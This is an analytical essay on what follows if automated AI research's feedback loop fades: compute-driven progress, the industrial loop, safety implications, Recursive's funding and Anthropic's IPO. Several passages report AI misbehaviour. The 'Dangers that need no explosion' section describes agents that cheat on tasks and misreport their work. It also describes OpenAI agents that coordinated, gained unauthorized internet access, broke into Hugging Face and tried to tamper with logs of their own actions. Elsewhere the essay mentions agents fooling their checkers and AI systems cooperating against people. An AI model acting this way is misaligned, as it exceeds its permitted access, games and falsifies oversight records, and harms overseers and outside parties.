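What happens next depends on what slowed the loop and what else keeps growing. There are four main possibilities, and one can turn into another:

- a temporary burst that fades, as in the example
- steady progress, at a pace set by the growth of compute
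- AI that is superhuman only at tasks with checkable answers
- a plateau

### How a burst runs out

A burst fades if r starts below 1 or later falls below it. Either is possible on existing estimates, since the ranges for two of the three fields that Ho and Whitfill studied include values below 1. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that there is a good chance r is high enough for a runaway loop, then discusses how quickly the loop would fade. Even people who expect an explosion expect r to fall below 1 eventually, but they disagree with skeptics about how many doublings come first.

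Ord lists several ceilings that could end the burst. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The best possible neural network may be much worse than the best possible algorithm, and the best silicon chip may be far from the physical limits of computing. Training data contain little of what people know but never write down. The first self-improving systems may also have flaws that stall them early. Two explosions could therefore stop at very different levels, and a burst that stalls with one kind of chip or algorithm might resume if someone invents another.

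### Steady progress from more compute

A loop that would fade with a fixed number of chips can sustain fast progress if the number keeps growing. If r is again 0.7, AI does all the research, and the company's research chips double every year, then after the initial burst software efficiency settles at about 2.3 doublings a year, or one every five months. The AI workforce depends on both chips and software, so it doubles 1 + 2.3 = 3.3 times a year, and 0.7 × 3.3 again gives 2.3 software doublings a year. The pace starts to fade if the company stops adding chips. The calculation leaves out crowding and any shortage of chips for experiments, but it shows how people could see years of rapid progress with no explosion under way.

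In a 2025 podcast, Epoch AI's Sevilla and Edelman treated this kind of future as the default and extrapolated existing trends. Edelman expected growth in the compute used for the largest training runs to slow from fivefold a year to between 2.5-fold and threefold. Part of the earlier growth came from longer runs, but a company gains little by training for more than a few months because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. If growth in research compute slowed in the same proportion, software progress in the model above would slow by 30 to 45 percent.

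Even with slower growth in compute, both thought AI could be writing most code by 2030. They also joked that economists would call a forecast of 10 percent annual economic growth by 2035 insane, while AI people would find it insanely low.

According to the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), compute and data could keep growing at the current rate until about 2030. That would allow training runs 10,000 times as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Around then, electricity supply would probably begin to limit growth. The cost of compute for the largest runs has also risen 2.8-fold each year, so this growth can continue only while someone is willing to pay for it.

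The record from 2012 to 2023 supports this outcome better than any of the others, because most of the progress in generative AI in those years came from larger models, more data and more compute. More recent evidence is less clear, because METR found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, so something else now matters too.

### Superhuman only where a program can check the answer

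Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects automated research to produce AI that looks superhuman on tests and disappoints elsewhere. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The argument goes like this:

1. AI gets good at the tasks it can practice.
2. For most work, the available text describes the task but doesn't record anyone doing it. Training on that text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.
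3. Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help when the relevant data don't exist.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap. An AI in a data center has no way to check whether its practice resembles the real task, and nobody knows what customers or voters will choose until they choose it.
5. Most abilities therefore have to wait until companies put AI to work across the economy.

Reed cites a finding that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass automatic grading. According to the OECD, gains from training models to reason seem to carry over to other tasks less well than gains from pre-training. If that continues, AI could stay limited to areas such as mathematics and structured coding. Ord notes that software could also use less and less compute without becoming better than people at work that nobody knows how to score.

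The first step is the weakest, because AI doesn't have to practice everything if skills learned from code and games carry over to messier work. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation, Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disagree about how suddenly AI will affect the world, but both want to watch for this kind of transfer. Narayanan, who expects gradual change, said that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view. Reed has no experiment that measures transfer and concedes that the claim about missing data is partly a guess.

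Research agents in 2026 fit Reed's description fairly closely, since they did well on tasks with a score and badly on open questions. But newer models became better at running experiments, which is some evidence of transfer. The effects of this outcome would still be serious. A program can check whether a hacking attempt worked, so AI could become superhuman at breaking into computers while remaining mediocre at most office work.

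### What a plateau would take

AI progress would level off only if larger models, reinforcement learning, better data and longer reasoning all stopped helping much at about the same time. The OECD points out that the link between scale and performance is an observed trend that isn't guaranteed to continue. Some experts think models mostly memorize and interpolate, which could limit what scale can achieve, though other researchers have found signs of real abstraction inside them.

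*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a scenario in which AI progress plateaus. Models in 2026 still make basic reasoning mistakes, developers run short of data, and agents learn to fool the programs that check their work. American investment then stalls. Progress did not plateau in the real 2026, so the scenario's dates are wrong, but the same causes could still produce a plateau later.

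Progress also slows in two of the five scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), so that by 2030 AI outperforms people at only a minority of mental tasks. The office gives no probabilities. It expects that even after a sharp slowdown, companies would find new ways to build existing models into products, so AI would keep becoming more useful for some time after the models stopped improving. A technical plateau before 2030 looks like the least likely of the four outcomes, because in late 2026 none of the main sources of progress had clearly run out.

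### The slower loop through chips, factories and robots

Slower feedback loops can speed up even as the software loop fades. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a rough research note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), distinguishes three loops: AI improves its own software, improves chip technology, and helps to produce more chips. Better software can be put to use almost immediately, but better chips usually take years because somebody has to build or refit the factories that make them.

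If AI also speeds up chip research, the combined loop can reach the threshold with lower returns to software research. The size of the AI workforce depends on software efficiency multiplied by the power of the chips, so gains in one reinforce gains in the other. At r = 0.7, software alone falls 0.3 short of the threshold of 1. Bloom and colleagues' data imply returns of about 5 for chip research. If doubling the AI workforce raised total effort in chip research by just 4 percent, or 0.06 of a doubling, chips would contribute the missing 0.3 (5 × 0.06). The value of 5 is probably too high for labor alone, but even with a value of 2, effort would need to rise by only 11 percent.

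*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* includes a simulation with a similar result. When AI does all the software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, growth reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. As in other such models, the singularity is not a literal prediction. The more useful findings are that explosive growth in the simulation requires little automation outside software and takes years to develop.

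Factories and robots could produce very fast growth without new technology. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that AI can do all the mental work people do, at a competitive cost, but never becomes superintelligent. Today people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would be pointless because there would be nobody to run them. If machines could do the work, output could go into building more machines, including robot workers.

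Binder used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Using 2017 production methods, such an economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half the output, each doubling would take 20 months. Leaving fossil fuels in the ground would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

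The start would be slower because few of the necessary robots exist and the machine tools to build them are scarce. Total production would take several years to double. Electricity would take about four years to double, then two more to double again. Robot production could grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. This growth would also help AI research, since data centers need chips and power. If the new factories doubled the supply of research chips every year, the faded software loop would return to about 2.3 doublings a year.

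Binder also answers the objection that some tasks will resist automation. If people still have to do one task in 20, those who did the other 19 can switch to it, so production could grow about 20-fold before workers ran short.

The estimate depends much more on its starting assumption than on the tables. Neither a plateau nor AI limited to checkable tasks would provide a machine that can do all human mental work. Binder argues that a system able to do every remote job could also control robots, and notes that people already do skilled physical work through remote-controlled machines. The OECD is more cautious, reporting that general-purpose robots lack good training data, cope badly with unfamiliar surroundings and struggle with long sequences of actions. An industrial loop is therefore most plausible after a burst that ends at or above human level, or after some years of steady progress.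 80,000 Hours estimates that the other feedback loops might take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for the one in software.

### More time and a smaller lead

The main safety benefit of a fading loop is time. Ord worries that self-improvement would speed up the development of dangerous abilities more than safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's response. Larger jumps between models would also give people less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. Both problems would ease if progress slowed.

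The leading company would also have less of an advantage. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a rival automates its research 6.6 months after the leader, when the leader's software is 16 times as efficient as when it started. When the leader finishes its tenth doubling, the rival is more than halfway through its own tenth. At r = 1.2, the leader would have finished all ten doublings before the rival began. A fading loop therefore makes it harder for one company or country to turn a short lead into lasting control.

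Narayanan thinks gradual progress also makes society more resilient, because people would meet weak versions of a problem first and build up defenses. Ajeya Cotra replied that this assumes defenders can rely on some AI systems to keep others in check. If the systems shared harmful goals, they might cooperate against people instead. Slower progress gives people more time to find out which of them is right.

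The extra time helps only if people use it. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could benefit a great deal from a large AI workforce, but it would benefit least if AI were superhuman only at tasks where a program can check the answer. A program can measure whether new training code runs faster, but it can't easily measure whether a model would behave well when nobody is watching. AI would then keep improving in measurable ways while safety work still depended on people. This disadvantage is partial, because some safety problems can be scored, and Anthropic's agents have already beaten a human method on one of them.

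### Dangers that need no explosion

If the burst fades, companies would keep using their very large workforce of AI systems to do research, with whatever faults those systems had when progress slowed. Chan and colleagues write that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and that recent generations have become harder to oversee. If people have lost the skills to check the research by then, slower progress would not restore those skills.

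An incident in 2026 shows what such systems can already do without an intelligence explosion. OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

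The Government Office for Science likewise finds that AI in general could do serious harm without any dramatic gain in ability. The harm could come from cyberattacks, dangerous scientific knowledge, systems that escape human control, or people's dependence on AI. In its "Open Frontier" scenario, progress slows but safeguards still fail to contain many of the harms. That combination is worrying partly because slower progress at the leading companies makes it easier for everyone else to catch up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Developers can't withdraw downloadable models once they release them.

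The industrial loop would bring its own political dangers. Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival, including weapons. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. A state with automated factories and an automated army would depend on its people much less, as some oil-rich states already do.

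A fade could also lead people to dismiss later warnings. If governments imposed costly restrictions because an explosion seemed close, and progress then slowed, many people would conclude that the warnings had been foolish, even if r turned out to be only slightly below 1. No study has measured how strong this reaction would be. But Narayanan argued in 2025 that governments would "rapidly lose legitimacy" if they took heavy-handed action against speculative risks, and pointed to the backlash against SB 1047, a fairly modest AI safety bill in California. Dismissing warnings would do the most damage if the slower loop through chips and factories then began to accelerate.

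Measures that are useful whether or not an intelligence explosion comes would reduce this problem. For biological weapons, for example, Narayanan would prefer screening orders for the materials needed to make a pathogen and checking customers' identities, since the world is badly prepared for pandemics even without AI.

### How to tell that the loop is fading

No single measurement would show that the loop was fading, but several together could.

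| Observation | Why it suggests fading | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of software efficiency takes longer, although AI does most of the research and has as much compute as before | Ideas are getting harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows | The company stops publishing its best methods or delays its releases |
| Progress slows whenever growth in compute slows | AI's own contribution can't sustain the pace | A temporary shortage of chips holds up experiments |
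| The generation time stops falling | The loop has reached the shortest time a round can take | The company chooses a longer training run to make a larger model |
| Agents need more and more experiments for each improvement that reaches the next model | They have used up the easy ideas or are repeating each other's work | Experiments have become cheaper, so agents test weaker ideas |
| Test scores rise, but results in trials of real work do not | AI is improving mainly at checkable tasks | People need time to learn how to use the new models |

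Outsiders can't see most of this. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their current generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. In the conversation with Narayanan, Cotra proposed looking inside companies for signs that staff were deferring to AI in broad areas, such as leading teams, buying equipment and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said that rapid growth in such deference would be strong evidence that sudden change was coming. If deference leveled off while the models kept scoring higher, that would suggest that some tasks were hard to automate.

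Anyone with good measurements should be able to detect a loop with r well below 1 fairly quickly. In the example, the fourth doubling takes 2.4 months at r = 0.7 and 0.7 months at r = 1.2, so the two would differ clearly within seven months. But real measurements are much worse. Chan and colleagues cite research that found the price of a fixed level of language model performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the task. Some of that drop came from cheaper hardware. A change of benchmark could easily hide a fade or make it look as if one had happened.

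The choice of scale can also mislead. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard player rating. But Ord notes that the same record looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a given opponent, because each fixed gain in Elo multiplies those odds. Similarly, progress that appears to slow on one scale may look steady on another. Measures tied to the loop itself, such as how much research work the same chips can do, are safer than general scores of ability.

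Benchmarks can understate or overstate progress. When models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores stop rising even if their abilities keep improving. METR's time horizon could rise sharply without much change in ability, because it behaves somewhat like the average time between failures. A system that improves from failing once in 100 tasks to once in 10,000 goes 100 times as long between failures, but its success rate rises only from 99 to 99.99 percent. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that the system never failed at that kind of task. It might still learn slowly, lack creativity or be unable to do other work.

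A genuine fade can also be temporary. Software progress might slow for several years while AI takes over more of the work in chip design, factories and power plants. Anyone who tracked only the models would miss this, so the observations should also cover how fast the supply of chips and electricity is growing and how much of the work of expanding it still requires people.

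## The money staked on acceleration

Investors are paying for new chips, data centers and power supplies before anyone knows whether the self-improvement loop will accelerate or fade. If it fades, a company whose only plan is self-improvement, such as Recursive, could lose nearly all its value. A company with paying customers, such as Anthropic, could still do well, but it may have promised to buy more computing power than it can use.

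### A startup whose product is the loop

Recursive, then called Recursive Superintelligence, announced in May 2026 that it had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. According to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026), the company had fewer than 30 employees and no product. The venture firms GV and Greycroft led the investment, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part. If the valuation includes the new money, the investors bought about 14 percent of the company and valued its team and plan at $4 billion.

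Besides Richard Socher, Recursive's founders include Jeff Clune, who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, and former senior researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use AI in their research, but they earn money by selling models, whereas Recursive treats the self-improvement loop as the product. Its roadmap starts with a system that has the abilities of "50,000 doctors" (presumably people with doctorates) and automates AI research.

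Investors could have paid this price even if they thought an explosion unlikely. If they want an average return of 20 percent a year for seven years, the company has to be worth about $17 billion on average at the end. A 3.6 percent chance of it being worth $465 billion would be enough, even if it were worth nothing otherwise. Anthropic's Jack Clark has estimated that there is about a 60 percent chance that some AI system will be able to train a more powerful successor by itself by the end of 2028. Someone who agreed might find Recursive cheap, although a larger company could easily build such a system first.

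In July, Recursive signed a $410 million contract to run its research on Amazon's cloud for several years. That is 63 percent of the money it had raised, which leaves $240 million for everything else. Amazon's announcement omits the contract's exact length and what Recursive owes if it uses less. If the contract runs three years, it comes to about $137 million a year.

Jason Bennett, who runs Amazon's cloud business with startups, said in the announcement that self-improving AI creates "a compounding demand for compute". That demand benefits Amazon but is a cost to Recursive. If the self-improvement loop weakens, Recursive's need for compute could keep compounding while its gains shrink.

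Recursive also can't win by size, because Anthropic's compute commitments are more than a thousand times as large. It has to get far more out of each chip than its rivals do. If it can't, it could charge other companies to speed up their code, or a larger company might buy it for its staff. Its investors would probably lose most of their money, but few other people would notice.

### Anthropic's share sale

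Anthropic sold 980 million shares on November 18 at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026).

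At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares people have a right to receive later (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*). On the first day of trading, the price briefly passed $114, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. It closed just over $97, a gain of 17 percent (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a lower value of $1.3 trillion at the closing price, probably because it counts only existing shares.

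Unlike Recursive, Anthropic has a large business. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. About $17 billion of this came in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts that quarter's growth at 45 percent over the previous one. These figures imply that revenue grew by about 150 percent in the second quarter, so growth had slowed sharply by the third.

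Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but most of this was an accounting charge. Its notes convertible into shares gained value as the company's value rose, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Its business was close to breaking even. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that the operating loss for the first half of the year was $693 million, or a profit of $1.6 billion by the company's own adjusted accounting.

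### Self-improvement in the prospectus

A company selling shares has to publish a prospectus describing its business and risks. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan built around "closing the loop", with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic had been more cautious in *When AI builds itself*, which called recursive self-improvement "not inevitable" and dated the closed loop "20XX?" on its timeline.

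The prospectus also presents self-improvement as a risk. Claude does a growing share of the company's research, including work on safety. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that misbehaving models "could undermine that work" and introduce weaknesses into the training of future ones. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a flaw in one model could then pass to the next and grow worse over several versions.

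Anthropic added to these warnings on November 2. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the company admitted it had once failed to notice a large acceleration in its research in time, and said this could happen again. Anthropic also said it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes possible. It is considering changing its safety policy to keep people in control of the process.

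This promise limits what shareholders can expect, because requiring human approval would cap the speed-up. Anyone who bought the shares hoping for a fully closed loop was therefore betting on something Anthropic says it won't build without supervision.

### How much growth the price assumes

A rough calculation shows what Anthropic has to achieve for buyers at $83 to earn an ordinary return:

1. Third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so the company sold for about 22 times its annual revenue.
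2. If shareholders want 10 percent a year, Anthropic has to be worth 1.5 × 1.1⁵, or about $2.4 trillion, after five years.
3. Suppose investors by then pay 25 times annual profit, a fairly generous price for a large company whose growth has slowed. Profit has to reach about $97 billion.
4. If a quarter of revenue is profit, revenue has to reach about $387 billion, which is 5.7 times the current level. That takes growth of 42 percent a year.

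| Share of revenue that is profit | Revenue needed after five years | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $644 billion | 57% |
| 25% | $387 billion | 42% |
| 35% | $276 billion | 32% |

The calculation ignores new shares the company issues, which would raise the required growth. Buyers who paid $97 need annual growth to be a few percentage points higher.

Growth of 42 percent a year is slow by the recent standards of Anthropic, whose revenue grew by more than that in the third quarter alone, and it doesn't obviously require an intelligence explosion. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that annualized revenue rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to over $9 billion in January 2026, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the company's faster progress at the start of that acceleration. But fast growth is much easier from $4 billion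 than from $68 billion. Revenue of $387 billion would be close to the 2025 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Ordinary progress could plausibly supply the revenue. I'd be wrong to treat profit as equally safe, because profit depends on staying ahead of competitors.

If the self-improvement loop fades, rivals and makers of free models have time to catch up, and customers can switch to whichever model is cheapest. Anthropic has already faced some of this competition. Mowshowitz blames its slower third quarter partly on unpopular Claude models and a strong competing model from OpenAI, while AI as a whole was improving quickly.

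### Bills that come due either way

Anthropic's costs are less flexible than its revenue. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at $750 billion. Other totals range from the $441 billion in the headline of *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) to Mowshowitz's $800 billion, probably because they count different agreements. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use of Claude fairly quickly. Missing certain payments could put the company in default on other agreements, which would force it to repay debts early and might cut off access to its chips.

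Suppose the $750 billion falls due evenly over seven years, at $107 billion a year. Anthropic's annual revenue would pass that amount in about 16 months if it grew 42 percent a year, but would take nearly five years at 10 percent. Anthropic held about $131 billion before the share sale and has raised another $107 billion, enough to cover the payments for a little over two years without any revenue. It could therefore survive a short slowdown, but might not survive several years of weak growth.

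Ordering too little compute is also expensive, because a company that does so can't serve its customers or run its experiments. Anthropic admits that it has underestimated its need for compute before. Its managers have to place these orders years ahead, without knowing whether r is above or below 1.

### The boom and the autumn sell-off

The largest technology companies are spending on a similar scale. In February 2026 Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, and Alphabet planned $175 to $185 billion, much of it for AI data centers. Profits from advertising, shopping and cloud computing cover much of this, but no longer all of it. By June, Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

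Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Nvidia and Google are buying Anthropic's stock, and Anthropic spends much of its money on computing from companies like them. Recursive has a similar arrangement with its chipmaker investors. Such deals can make sense for everyone involved, but they make the companies financially dependent on one another. If Anthropic grew less than expected, these suppliers would lose sales at the same time as their shares in it lost value.

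AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record. An index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. After another drop on December 4, the Nasdaq was slightly lower than a month earlier. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. Oreskovic also mentions a leadership shake-up at Nvidia and a public backlash against data centers.

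None of these causes shows that AI has stopped improving. On the same day, November 5, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. A share price depends on future profits, interest rates and politics as well as on the technology, and faster progress can even lower it if competition passes the gains to customers. Slower sales growth would be slightly better evidence of a technical slowdown, but it can also have other causes, as it did in Anthropic's third quarter.

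The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers has so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money goes on imports. Adding the extra spending by people whose shares have risen brings the total to about 0.6 percent. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". By these figures, the direct loss to the US economy would be modest if the boom ended, and much of the lost construction work and chip sales would be abroad. The figures don't include the damage from any lender failures, which would depend on how much of the building relied on debt.

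### What happened to expert systems

AI companies have been through a collapse before. In the 1980s, businesses bought expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. The best-known one, XCON, chose compatible parts for customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (now an adviser to Recursive). By their account, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and then many companies failed because they couldn't deliver what they had promised.

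The programs were expensive to maintain and made foolish mistakes outside their narrow subjects. People had to write every new rule, and a new rule could conflict with old ones, so each improvement tended to take more work than the last. Many of the programs ran on computers built for the Lisp programming language. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations could now do the same work for less.

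The failure of the Lisp machine makers is the most useful part of this history for judging the current boom. They failed while computers were improving rapidly, and partly because of that improvement. Cheap downloadable models could likewise ruin an AI company even if AI progress doesn't slow. The expert system XCON also saved real money, but the industry still crashed.

The comparison is poor in other ways. Anthropic takes in more revenue in a quarter than the whole expert-systems industry did in a year, and its models improve with more data and compute, without someone writing each rule. But AI research now needs enormous numbers of chips, so a bust would hit it more directly. Researchers in the late 1980s could work on neural networks with modest computers, so the expert-systems bust did limited harm to the ideas that came next.

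### How a funding squeeze would slow research

If investors lost confidence, companies would find it harder to sell shares and borrow, so they would postpone new data centers. Sites already under construction would still open, so the supply of compute might keep growing quickly for a year or more. After that, laboratories would have fewer new chips for experiments and training. Their models would improve more slowly, customers would have less reason to increase their spending, and investors would have another reason to hold back.

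The damage depends on how close the software loop is to sustaining itself. If AI does all the research and the chip supply grows steadily, software efficiency eventually doubles r/(1 − r) times for each doubling of the chip supply, as long as r is below 1. The table shows how many times software efficiency doubles in a year.

| r | Chips double every year | Chips double every two years |
|---|---|---|
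| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

Halving the growth of chips halves the pace of software progress in every row, but the absolute loss is largest just below the threshold. Above the threshold, software progress can accelerate on existing chips, so slower chip growth would matter mainly if it came before AI could do all the research, or if experiments needed more compute than those chips could provide.

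Even without a crash, compute can't keep growing at its recent pace on the revenue implied by Anthropic's share price. The cost of compute for the largest training runs has been rising 2.8-fold a year. At that rate it would grow about 170-fold in five years, while revenue in the central calculation grows 5.7-fold. Investors who expect only ordinary growth should therefore expect growth in compute to slow.

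But a crash would also make chips and data center space cheaper, and a company with plenty of cash could buy them from weaker rivals. Laboratories could also move chips from serving customers to research, or put more effort into software that needs less compute. Anthropic's fixed contracts would protect its research in a mild squeeze, because its supply of compute would keep growing for as long as it could pay. The contracts would make a severe squeeze worse, because if Anthropic defaulted, it could lose a large part of that supply at once.
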